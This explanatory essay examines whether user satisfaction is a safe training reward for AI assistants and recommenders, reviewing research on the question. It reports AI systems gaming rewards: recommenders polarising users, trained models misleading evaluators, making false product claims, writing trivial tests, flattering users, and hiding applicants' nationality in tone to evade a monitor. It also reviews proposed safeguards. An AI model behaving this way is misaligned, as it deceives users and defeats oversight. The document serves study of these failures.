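The recommender learned a strategy in three phases. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out the user's politics. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicked, and in the second half it showed left-wing posts to the user, who was now more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It gave centrists what they liked, since it could not polarise them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues later studied similar targeting of susceptible users in language models. The recommender also used the same strategy on types of user that were absent from training.

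By a rough calculation, the strategy could get slightly more clicks than showing only left-wing posts. Thirty left-wing posts at the strong left user's initial rate would get 12 clicks. If 16 right-wing posts were enough to raise that rate to 75%, they would get about 1.6 clicks and the remaining 14 left-wing posts about 10.5, for a total of 12.1.

The advantage of deliberately polarising users seems to have been small. A simple alternative that recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the most successful source earned similar rewards, though its random recommendations would have polarised some users too. Still, the recommender learned deliberate polarisation each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it. They had chosen Q-learning because, given enough training, it finds the best policy, even if that policy is only slightly better than the others. When the advantage is this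 small, a modest penalty on influence might remove it.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested such a penalty. They compared the tastes users developed under a recommender with the users' initial tastes and with the tastes they would have developed if shown items at random. The random items approximated having no recommender. The penalised version earned reward for satisfying all three sets of tastes. The table shows how well the chosen items suited each set, averaged over 1,000 simulated users.

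| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender did best on the measure that companies usually watch and worst on the other two. The penalised version did well on the measures it was trained to improve, so the more informative result is that engagement fell by about 30%, which a company would notice. The penalty also worked when the recommender trained only on a model of users learned from records of what they had seen and chosen, which a real company could collect.

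All these simulations assume that recommendations change people, and Carroll and colleagues deliberately made some tastes yield more reward than others. The results therefore can't show how easily real users change, but they do show that an agent trained with standard methods can learn to increase its reward by influencing users, even if nobody specifies that strategy.

### Teachers, doctors and manipulation

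One objection to this line of argument is that changing people's tastes is often the point of a service. A teacher who gets a bored pupil to enjoy algebra has changed the pupil's tastes, and a doctor who persuades a smoker to quit may have done the same. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of software that chooses the order of maths exercises, which would be useless if it had no influence on students. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, add that preferences form and change through experience anyway, and that schools and public health campaigns shape them deliberately.

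The objection refutes any proposal to ban influence altogether, but it doesn't justify using satisfaction as the reward. That reward doesn't distinguish between a pupil who has come to enjoy algebra and one who has come to enjoy easy lessons. Teachers usually face another check, such as an exam set by someone else.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues examine four features that might separate manipulation from acceptable influence. One is *incentive*, which is present when changing the person raises the system's reward. This applies to the 16.7-day example, but also to a good tutor whose grateful pupils give high ratings. Another is *intent*, which is present when the system acts as if it were planning the change. Kasirzadeh and Evans offer a related test, which compares the trained policy with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences.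 If the two differ, the system is exploiting its influence. Researchers can run this test in a simulation but not on real users.

*Covertness* is the feature most definitions of manipulation share. According to Carroll, Chan and colleagues, people are persuaded if they know about the influence and meaningfully agree to it, coerced if they know but don't agree, and manipulated only if they are unaware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes manipulation as changing people's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness or consent. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adds that the system steers people towards an objective hidden from them. It is hard to say how much a user must know, because someone may know that an assistant learns from ratings without realising that its remarks about direct flights are part of a pattern that raises its ratings.

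The remaining feature is *harm*, which has to be judged against a baseline. If the baseline is how people were before, any change counts as possible harm, even learning the news. How they would have developed without the system is a better baseline, but someone has to decide what "without the system" means, and people can also develop badly on their own. Manipulation is also not always clearly harmful. Changing the default on organ donor forms greatly increases registrations by exploiting people's inertia, and many would call that beneficial.

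A more practical test is to ask the users. A platform could ask them how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later whether they approve of how they have changed. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, suggests that influence may be acceptable if it serves the user's own goals, is transparent and leaves room for informed refusal. Bob's conversion would pass the test if the platform asked only afterwards, since the converted Bob is pleased with it, and the poet's misery would pass if it asked only beforehand. Requiring approval at both times would rule out both, but it would also block some changes that people can't appreciate until they have made them, such as acquiring a taste for difficult music.

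Kanwal and Tran propose building such limits into the agent's objective. The agent would try to improve the person's wellbeing, but only through policies that keep certain measures within set limits. One measure adds up the conflict between the person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values over time. Another is how far the person, looking back with their final preferences, would reject what happened. Bob would again pass the second test, so the proposal also limits manipulation and requires beliefs to be grounded in evidence. The proposal is still a sketch, and no experiment shows that a system could measure these things in a real person. Someone also has to set the limits, and a company that profits from satisfied users has a reason to set them loosely.

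## The view that satisfaction is evidence, not a quantity to maximise

An agent can treat a user's satisfaction as evidence of what the user wants without trying to maximise it. A cook can learn something about a guest's tastes from what the guest leaves on the plate without making empty plates the goal. Researchers have proposed several ways to build agents that use ratings like this. Each fixes part of the process that leads from the agent's work to what the user believes, feels and reports, and then to the recorded reward.

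### Praise that keeps an agent from finishing

In W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone's TAMER framework, a person trains an agent by watching it and pressing one key to approve and another to disapprove. People take a moment to react, so TAMER spreads each key press over the agent's last few actions. It trains a model to predict the reward the person would give for each action. The agent then picks the action with the highest predicted reward without counting later rewards, so the learning is myopic.

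Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), reviewed 46 people who had used TAMER to teach an agent either to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car out of a valley. All but one gave more positive reward than negative.

This generosity can mislead an agent that looks further ahead. Suppose a robot is learning to walk to a door, where the task ends. If walking in a loop brings more praise than criticism, the robot gains reward on every lap, but reaching the door would end the rewards. Knox and Stone call this the *positive circuits* problem. If the loop earns an average of 0.5 per step and the robot multiplies the value of reward by γ = 0.99 for each step of delay, circling forever is worth about 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 50. The robot will avoid the door unless reaching it is worth more than that. With γ = 1, circling forever has infinite value, so no finite reward for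 reaching the door is enough.

Knox and Stone used reward models learned from 19 of the trainers to train new cars with different values of γ. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible driving, and at γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. Yet for every trainer, the car collected more predicted reward at γ = 1 than at γ = 0.

The trainers had been teaching myopic agents and might have rewarded a far-sighted one differently. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) therefore had people train agents that were already using the γ under test, in a small maze. Performance still collapsed as γ approached 1, and 86.6% of the trainers created positive circuits. Knox and Stone also noticed that earlier systems trained by people had all used unusually low values of γ, apparently without anyone remarking on it. Cobot's was 0.7, so a reward three steps away counted for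 about a third of its value.

Myopic learning forces the trainer to micromanage. The agent learns which actions the trainer likes but not where the trainer wants it to go, so it can't find another route if someone blocks the usual one. As an alternative, Knox and Stone sent the agent back to the start whenever it reached the goal and let the rewards continue. Agents with γ = 0.99 then learned the maze well, including both the goal's location and the steps to it. This worked less well when the agent mostly updated its estimates for nearby squares, as agents in larger environments usually must.

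A far-sighted booking assistant that earns praise for each promising message has a similar incentive to prolong the search for a flight. Myopic learning removes that incentive by changing how the agent uses the recorded rewards. It doesn't correct the user's beliefs, so a false confirmation that pleases the user immediately will still earn a high reward.

### Reward as a comment on an action

For the 2015 thesis *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, Ho asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path around a garden and into a house. Each person watched 24 single moves and responded to each on a scale from an electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). A dog that followed the path almost to the house and then cut back through the garden to the start would have received an average total of 1.20 per lap, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 people. People may give rewards this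 way because they mean them as comments on the dog's behaviour rather than as a quantity to maximise.

Seventeen of the trainers rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 rewarded any move that stayed on the path, even one leading away from the house, so a dog could have earned treats by walking back and forth. In a later experiment, a dog completed the task perfectly for seven days in a row and then walked the lap. Of the 41 people training it, 21 still gave more reward than punishment for the lap as a whole.

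Some people did adapt when they trained real learning algorithms. When the dog always did exactly what it had learned, some trainers noticed that it was acting to collect rewards and stopped praising the intermediate steps. When the dog also made random moves, most trainers kept to their original approach. Chatbot users see the chatbot's policy much less clearly than either group saw the dog's.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), describe a learner suited to such teachers. It considers the possible behaviours the teacher may have in mind and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule:

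probability of a target behaviour given the feedback ∝ its prior probability × the probability of each piece of feedback if that behaviour were the target.

The learner then acts according to the likely targets. A child who gets sweets for using the toilet would conclude that using the toilet is right, rather than that it is a good way to get sweets. Such a learner gains nothing by walking another lap, because it isn't trying to collect treats.

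Treating satisfaction as evidence of what the user wants stops the assistant from aiming at satisfaction itself, but the assistant still learns as if the user knows what it did. If it falsely confirms a booking that failed, a user who believes the confirmation will sincerely praise the assistant, which will infer that the user wants failed bookings handled this way.

### Acting on predicted approval

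In 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action if the overseer thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. It does not choose actions to get higher ratings later.

If such an agent could take over the computer that stores its ratings, it would consider only what its overseer would think of the takeover, and the overseer would presumably object. The agent can still carry out long plans, such as finding a flight for next summer, as long as the overseer can see why each step is useful.

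The proposal therefore removes the incentive to interfere with future ratings or the record of them. It doesn't specify how the agent learns what the overseer would approve of. Someone who thought carefully about a false confirmation and could check the airline's records would reject it. But if the agent learns from users who press thumbs-up within seconds, it may predict their quick reactions rather than what they would approve of on reflection.

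### Reward as evidence about a hidden goal

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the person giving the reward has a *utility function*, which assigns a value to each state of the world. The agent doesn't know this function, so it uses the rewards it observes as evidence about which states have high value, and tries to bring those states about. An observed reward can differ from the person's judgement if the agent has tampered with its sensors.

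Treating reward as evidence isn't enough. If the agent takes every reward at face value, it concludes from a reward of 1 that the state is worth 1. The expected utility of any plan then equals its expected reward, just as in ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent that plans to make its sensor show 1 therefore also expects to believe that the resulting state is worth 1.

Everitt and Hutter solve this by having the agent predict both the reward it will observe in each state and how much the person values that state, based on its current beliefs about the person's utility function. The agent may take an action only if the two predictions have the same probability distribution in every state that might result. Tampering usually fails this test because the agent is certain it will observe a high reward but not certain that the person values the resulting state highly.

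To see why the restriction works, write *B*(*r*|*s*) for the probability of observing reward *r* in state *s*, and *C* for the agent's beliefs about the utility function *u*. If *B*(*r*|*s*) = *C*(*r*|*s*), then averaging over the rewards the agent expects to see gives

Σ *B*(*r*|*s*) × *C*(*u*|*s*, *r*) = Σ *C*(*u*) × *C*(*r*|*s*, *u*) = *C*(*u*).

The agent can't expect an action to shift its beliefs in any particular direction, although the reward it actually observes can still teach it something. Similarly, deciding to look in the fridge tells you nothing about whether there is milk, but looking does. The value of an action becomes

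*V*(*a*) = Σ *B*(*s*|*a*) × *C*(*u*) × *u*(*s*),

which doesn't contain the observed reward, so the agent gains nothing by forging it.

In the booking example, suppose the assistant estimates a 5% chance that the user would be content without a flight, but a 90% chance that they would give a false confirmation a thumbs-up. Because the two estimates differ, the assistant can't send the false confirmation. This protects both the user's belief and the stored rating, but only if the 5% estimate doesn't depend on ratings from misled users. An assistant that had learned from many such ratings might put both estimates at 90%, and false confirmations would then pass the test.

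Everitt and Hutter also assume that rewards are accurate unless the agent deliberately tampers with them, so their argument doesn't cover users who make honest mistakes. They analyse an agent that takes only one action, and they leave open how to give an agent suitable initial beliefs about a person's utility function.

### When an agent can rig what it learns

An agent that keeps asking people what they want may learn to ask in ways that produce convenient answers. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what one parent recommends. The child can earn a reward of 10 if told to become a banker, but only 1 if told to become a doctor. The child chooses which parent to ask, and so can seek the recommendation that allows the higher reward.

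| What the parents would say | Kind of learning | Effect of choosing a parent |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and are equally likely to favour either career | Uninfluenceable | None, because both would give the same answer |
| Each is equally likely to favour either career, whatever the other thinks | Unriggable but influenceable | It can change the answer, but not in a direction the child can predict |
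| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | Riggable | The child picks the career by picking the parent |

A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's choices can't change the reward function it learns on average. It is *uninfluenceable* if facts outside the agent's control determine the reward function, so the agent can only discover those facts. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

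An agent with a riggable learning process may make choices that are bad by every standard it might learn. Suppose a child loses 2 points for asking the mother. If the child's goal were already fixed, asking the father would be better for both a future banker (10 points against 8) and a future doctor (1 against −1). But asking the mother leads the child to become a banker and score 8, while asking the father leads the child to become a doctor and score 1, so the child asks the mother despite the penalty.

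An agent can still manipulate an unriggable learning process. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent whose colour in a chess game depends on a coin toss. It normally earns reward if its own colour wins, but before the toss it can reverse the rule and earn reward if the other colour wins. Either way, white and black are equally likely to be the rewarded colour, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still reverse the rule, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning it.

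For the booking assistant, an uninfluenceable process would learn whether the user had wanted a direct flight before the assistant mentioned it. The assistant could not then make its task easier by asking, "You wouldn't mind one short stop, would you?" This prevents the agent from distorting what it learns about the user's wishes. It doesn't ensure that the user's stated wishes are wise, and designers still have to decide which facts should determine the reward.

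### Ignoring the benefits of changing the user

Designers can also let an agent affect its user without giving it credit for doing so. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the environment *delicate* if its desired state is hard to specify and an agent could easily manipulate it in harmful ways, as with a person's political beliefs. They draw the agent's effects as a causal diagram, remove the paths from its action to the delicate part, and train it on the reward its action produces through the remaining paths. In practice, designers estimate how the delicate part would have developed under some harmless default policy, and calculate the reward as if it had developed that way.

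One example is an agent that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1. The short route would earn 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short route. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate, the agent calculates its reward as though the person will stay where they are, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long route. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent will use the short route.

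The second test used the simulated news service in which Krueger and colleagues had studied hidden incentives. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt treated readers' interests as delicate but let the recommender earn their loyalty. Interests drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, with similar accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. They still drifted because the simulated readers become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their interests. The method removes an agent's incentive to change people, but does not prevent changes that the agent's ordinary behaviour causes.

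If the booking assistant's designers treated the user's taste for direct flights as delicate, the assistant would gain nothing by talking the user out of that taste. They couldn't treat the user's beliefs about the booking the same way, because that would remove not only the reward for a false confirmation but also any reward for usefully telling the user that the booking had failed. Both work by changing what the user believes. The designers would also need a reasonable causal model of the user and an estimate of the user's tastes.

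### Rating after the consequences

A more direct way to protect the user's beliefs is to ask for a rating only once the user knows what happened. But this is slow, and exposing people to bad outcomes for training may be unethical. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead simulate the consequences of an answer and show them to the evaluator before asking for a rating.

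Even an inaccurate simulation of the outcome can remove one incentive to deceive. Without hindsight, the evaluator has to predict the outcome, and the agent can gain by making that prediction more optimistic. If the simulator gets its facts from a source other than the agent, the agent's claims can't change those facts.

Liang and colleagues trained shopping assistants based on small Llama models. The assistant knew the features of three products, which a simulated customer could learn only by asking. A larger Llama model played the customer, simulated the outcomes and gave the feedback. When the assistants were trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. One assistant told a customer who needed an 8K screen that two of the televisions had one, when none did. After training with simulated outcomes, the assistant told the customer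 that none of the televisions had an 8K screen.

They then recruited 200 people to shop with the trained assistants. Participants rated the service, found out whether anything they had bought met their requirements, and rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product. A purchase that failed the requirements was worth −1, and buying nothing was worth 0. A suitable purchase was worth up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

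| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant. The participants weren't spending their own money on products they needed. But they were real people judging assistants trained on simulated feedback, which makes the result more convincing than the simulation alone.

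The shoppers learned exactly whether a product met their requirements. Real users may never discover a problem, and then even a late rating will be wrong. In the booking example, suppose users who discover a false confirmation give it 0.05 on average, while those who don't still give it 0.9. Suppose also that honesty now earns 0.5 instead of the original 0.2, because users who heard about the problem in time could buy another ticket. If a share *h* of false confirmations stays hidden, honesty earns more when

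0.9*h* + 0.05 × (1 − *h*) < 0.5,

or when *h* is below about 53%. If honesty still earned only 0.2, the limit would be about 18%. Applying the earlier formula for training with a KL penalty, with β = 0.1 and false confirmations starting at 1%, gives these results:

| False confirmations that stay hidden | Their average rating | How often the trained assistant gives them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.135 | 0.03% |
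| 50% | 0.475 | 0.8% |
| 80% | 0.73 | 9% |
| 100% | 0.9 | 36% |

Even if the average share of false confirmations that stay hidden is below the limit, training can make them more common when some are harder to discover than others. Suppose half of the initial false confirmations are crude and stay hidden 10% of the time, while the other half are subtle and stay hidden 90% of the time. The average is 50%, which is below the limit. But training almost eliminates the crude ones and makes the subtle ones more common, so false confirmations rise from 1% to about 10.5% of answers. Late ratings therefore need to expose even the most convincing false confirmations.

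Hindsight doesn't help once an assistant has gradually changed the user's tastes, because the user may know every fact about a booking and still rate it highly.

### Approval before the consequences

Giving approval before the outcome can help with that kind of gradual influence. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine short-sighted training with a far-sighted judge. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each step, an overseer estimates how useful the agent's action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. Training then credits the action only with

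immediate reward + the overseer's approval.

This training method applies an idea close to Christiano's. The agent can learn a long plan if the overseer understands why each step is useful, but it gets no credit for an early action that makes a later reward easier to obtain. It can still gain reward by misleading the overseer about the current step.

In one test, a Gemini model wrote checks for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial checks, so it scored highly with programs that didn't solve the task. The model trained with MONA earned less observed reward but did better on a separate set of thorough checks, despite receiving the same feedback.

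In another test, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan using only the summary. The test was designed so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality didn't catch it. With MONA, changing the applicant's nationality had no noticeable effect on the decision.

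The drawback is that an agent trained this way can't easily learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a mistake. Silver and Sutton object to "prejudgement" for the same reason, but MONA's developers accept this limit for the sake of safety. They don't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, which they thought people could still monitor and correct by other means.

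Like other myopic training, MONA does not remove one-step tricks such as false confirmations and most flattery. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues found that showing the overseer simulated consequences to catch these tricks can be dangerous. They repeated the loan test, basing approval of each summary on how well a separate, frozen model's decision turned out. The agent again learned to hide the nationality in the tone, and the frozen model responded to it. They argue that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, and that other methods, such as tools that help people evaluate answers, should deal with one-step deception.

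The two experiments used different kinds of outcome. In the shopping test, a good outcome meant the customer had a suitable product, and the assistant couldn't change a television's resolution by talking about it. In the loan test, the outcome favoured decisions based on nationality, so showing it to the overseer brought back the behaviour the designers wanted to prevent. An airline's record of a booking is more like the television's resolution, as long as the assistant can't edit it. Rewarding a user's contentment after a year with the assistant is riskier, because the assistant has had that year to influence it.

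## Does a satisfied user mean a user who was helped?

The case for letting users set the reward depends on the assumption that satisfied users have usually been helped. That assumption can fail in three ways. A user may be wrong about what the assistant did, like a traveller who thinks it made a booking when it didn't. A user may understand and like an answer but be worse off for following it. Or the signal may measure satisfaction incorrectly, as when someone closes the app because they have what they need and the software records a loss of interest. A better questionnaire would help only with this last failure, and better-informed users might still like bad advice, so each failure needs its own evidence.

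### When the user is wrong about the work

In the best-known experiment on mistaken approval, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They then asked people to judge 250 outputs per task from each model, before and after training. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to choose between two answers and could see the passage and the model's argument. For the programs, 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

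The question-answering model was trained with one of two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other was trained on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The programming reward simulated a hurried student's judgement by giving 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests. In the table, the error rate is how often evaluators judged wrongly, and the last column shows how often they accepted a wrong answer.

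| Training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' accuracy barely changed. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance. Students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort. The model trained to answer questions invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The model trained to program wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so students relied on a few simple tests, which the wrong programs often passed.

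Later work has weakened this result considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut each story off after a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words). By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models received none of the story. A model trained this way has no means of learning to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model ended up giving the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

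They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full stories, a newer Llama model and room for the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. They didn't repeat the human study or the other two set-ups, but they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short. Wen's team replied that the limits were part of the design, since real judges can't read a long article for every answer either.

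The evaluators were misled, so the experiment still shows that people can come to accept more wrong answers from a model trained on a stand-in for their approval. It no longer shows that ordinary training has this effect when the model can find the right answer. That condition matters a lot for a user-satisfaction reward, since people often ask an assistant about something because they can't check it themselves, and the assistant sometimes doesn't know either.

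In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the assistant does have the facts. They reused the simulated shop from their work on hindsight ratings and controlled what the assistant knew about the one feature the customer wanted. The table shows how often a small Llama model said the cheapest product had that feature, before and after training for immediate satisfaction.

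| What the assistant's information showed | Said yes before training | Said yes after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three cases were equally common in the test, so the table also shows how often a yes was correct. Before training, a yes was correct 73% of the time (87.5 ÷ (87.5 + 20.9 + 11.8)). After training, it was correct 39% of the time, little better than the 33% a customer could assume without asking. Meanwhile, the share of answers that got a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

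The assistant seems to have kept track of the truth and stopped reporting it. Liang and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions to find the probability *p* it gave to each statement, and compared this with whether it asserted the statement to the customer (*y* = 1) or denied it (*y* = 0). Their measure of indifference to truth is

1 − |correlation between *p* and *y*|,

which is 0 if claims follow beliefs exactly (or reverse them exactly, as a consistent liar's would) and 1 if the two are unrelated. Training raised it by 0.285. Misleading statements that were literally true, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks, also did more damage after training. The associated loss in the value of the customer's choice grew from 0.49 to 0.89, on a scale where a suitable purchase is worth at most 1.

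The effect was much smaller outside the shop. Across 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant, four types of misleading language became 8–10% more frequent, compared with 27–58% in the shop. The models were also small, and the shop scenario rewarded optimism unusually directly. Still, the assistant said yes when it had been told the answer was no, which missing information can't explain.

### Judging work that is partly out of sight

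Users of an assistant that searches the web or runs software see only part of what it does. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what training on such users' feedback leads to. In their model, the user sees some observations, forms a belief about what happened, and gives feedback according to how good that would be on average. Training therefore favours the policy with the highest *apparent* value:

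apparent value = Σ (probability the user gives to each possible course of events) × (its true value).

Suppose a user asks for an airport transfer along with the flight. These figures are invented. A successful booking is worth 4 and happens half the time. A failed one costs a fee, worth −2, or −3 if the assistant hides the failure, because the user then can't reclaim the fee. If the assistant reports failures, the average value is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. If it hides them, the true average is only 0.5. But the user who hears nothing about a transfer may assume that the assistant never tried, which is worth 0. If the user gives probability *p* to a hidden failure, hiding has an apparent value of

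0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3*p* = 2 − 1.5*p*.

This exceeds 1 whenever *p* is below two-thirds, so a user who sees a 50% chance that silence means a hidden failure will still train the assistant to hide failures.

Lang and colleagues prove that there are only two ways for such training to go wrong, provided that each course of events always produces the same observations. Write *J* for a policy's average true value and *J*obs for its average apparent value. Let *E*⁺ be the average amount by which the user overestimates the work and *E*⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then for any policy

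*J*obs − *J* = *E*⁺ − *E*⁻.

When no policy both looks best and is best, the one that looks best has a higher *J*obs and a lower *J* than the one that is best, so its *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ must be larger. This means that its *E*⁺ is higher, its *E*⁻ is lower, or both. If *E*⁺ is higher, the policy looks better partly because the user overestimates it more, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*. If *E*⁻ is lower, the policy has given up real value to keep the user from underrating it, which they call *overjustification*. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole hour with a supervisor describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan next week's. An assistant would be doing the same if it padded each answer with a description of how diligently it had worked.

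The theorem doesn't establish how large either problem will be. Both disappear in the unrealistic case where the user knows the assistant's policy exactly and reasons perfectly about it. In the transfer example, a user who knew that the assistant always tries would take silence to mean a hidden failure, so *p* would be 1 and honesty would earn the higher reward. Experience might bring real users closer to this knowledge, but only if they find out about some of the failures.

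Designers could instead correct for what users believe. If they knew a user's beliefs, they could work backwards from the feedback to what the user values. In small tests with a simulated user, this led to the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck. It can't always work, because a user who can't tell two situations apart gives the same feedback in both. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the idea further. Its example is a robot hand that stops in front of a ball and gets praise from someone who thinks it has grasped the ball. A learner that accounted for this mistaken belief could infer that the person wants the ball grasped. This work is also theoretical, and nobody has shown that designers can learn real users' beliefs well enough to apply the method.

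### When the user likes advice that does harm

Advice about a quarrel can mislead without containing a false statement. The assistant hears one side and agrees with it, and the user leaves feeling better. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., *Science*, 2026) compared 11 language models with people who had answered the same kinds of request for advice. The models endorsed the user's actions about 49% more often than people did. On posts from a Reddit forum where readers had agreed that the poster was in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

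They then ran experiments with about 2,400 people. Some participants read about a conflict, while others discussed one from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who received flattering responses became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the flattering system more and were more inclined to use it again. Participants rated the flattering and unflattering versions as about equally objective, so they seem not to have noticed the flattery.

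The study measured what people intended to do after a short exchange. It didn't follow them to see whether they apologised or whether an apology would have helped, and some people in a quarrel are right to stand firm. Reddit's readers also heard only one side of each quarrel. But the experiments randomly varied the response, so the flattery caused both the change in attitude and the higher ratings. A company that compared the two versions by satisfaction would choose the one that left people less willing to repair their relationships.

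Asking users for a rating after they know the consequences worked for televisions, but it would help less here. Someone who never apologises doesn't learn that the friend would have forgiven them. They see that the friendship ended, and may well thank the assistant for warning them about the friend.

### When the signal misreports satisfaction

Even where satisfaction is a good guide, developers usually have to infer it from behaviour. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) checked how well this works for AI overviews, the generated summaries above a list of search results. They collected 6,589 searches from a commercial search engine, where users had rated the overview from 1 to 5 in a pop-up questionnaire, and 554 searches by 31 people in a laboratory. For each search, they also knew what the user had looked at, clicked on and searched for next.

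The table shows correlations between users' ratings and several attempts to predict them, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

| Basis of the prediction | Search engine | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A simple rule about clicks and rephrased searches | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| A simple rule about time spent reading | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| An automated score for how relevant the overview is (TruLens) | 0.32 | 0.23 |
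| An automated score for how faithful the overview is to its sources (RAGAs) | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| A language model that interprets each action in context | 0.46 | 0.41 |

The simple rules do badly because the same action can have opposite meanings. In ordinary search, spending more than 30 seconds on a page is a good sign. Below an AI overview, it may mean that the overview failed to answer the question, or that it answered so well that the user wanted to read more. The language model could sometimes distinguish these cases by comparing the page with the overview. But its predictions, which had a correlation of 0.46 with users' ratings, still accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in those ratings (0.46² = 0.21).

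The faithfulness score has almost no relationship with satisfaction. This could be because automated scores make mistakes, or because nearly all the overviews were faithful, which would leave little variation to detect. But three other automated measures did little better, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.15. These weak correlations fit the evidence on mistaken users, since most people don't open the sources to check a summary. Wang and colleagues suggest using predicted satisfaction as a reward for training the overviews, but satisfaction hardly depends on whether the summary is supported.

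The evidence from video recommendation is more favourable. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-tap question on the Chinese platform Kuaishou: "Are you satisfied with this video?" Users who answered yes had engaged with the video more than they usually did, and those who answered no had engaged less. The team then trained the recommender on the answers as well as on behaviour, and tested it for a week on about 5% of traffic. Satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5% in the two parts of the service they tested, and watch time rose by 0.6% and 0.5%.

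So stated satisfaction and behaviour can agree on average and improve together. But the question appears only after someone has watched for at least seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so people who leave at once aren't asked. It also can't capture regret after an evening of watching. Li and colleagues treat longer use of the app as a sign of lasting value, but a sceptic would want evidence that it is. Meta's evidence for its heart reactions has the same limitation, since it rests on a correlation with people coming back.

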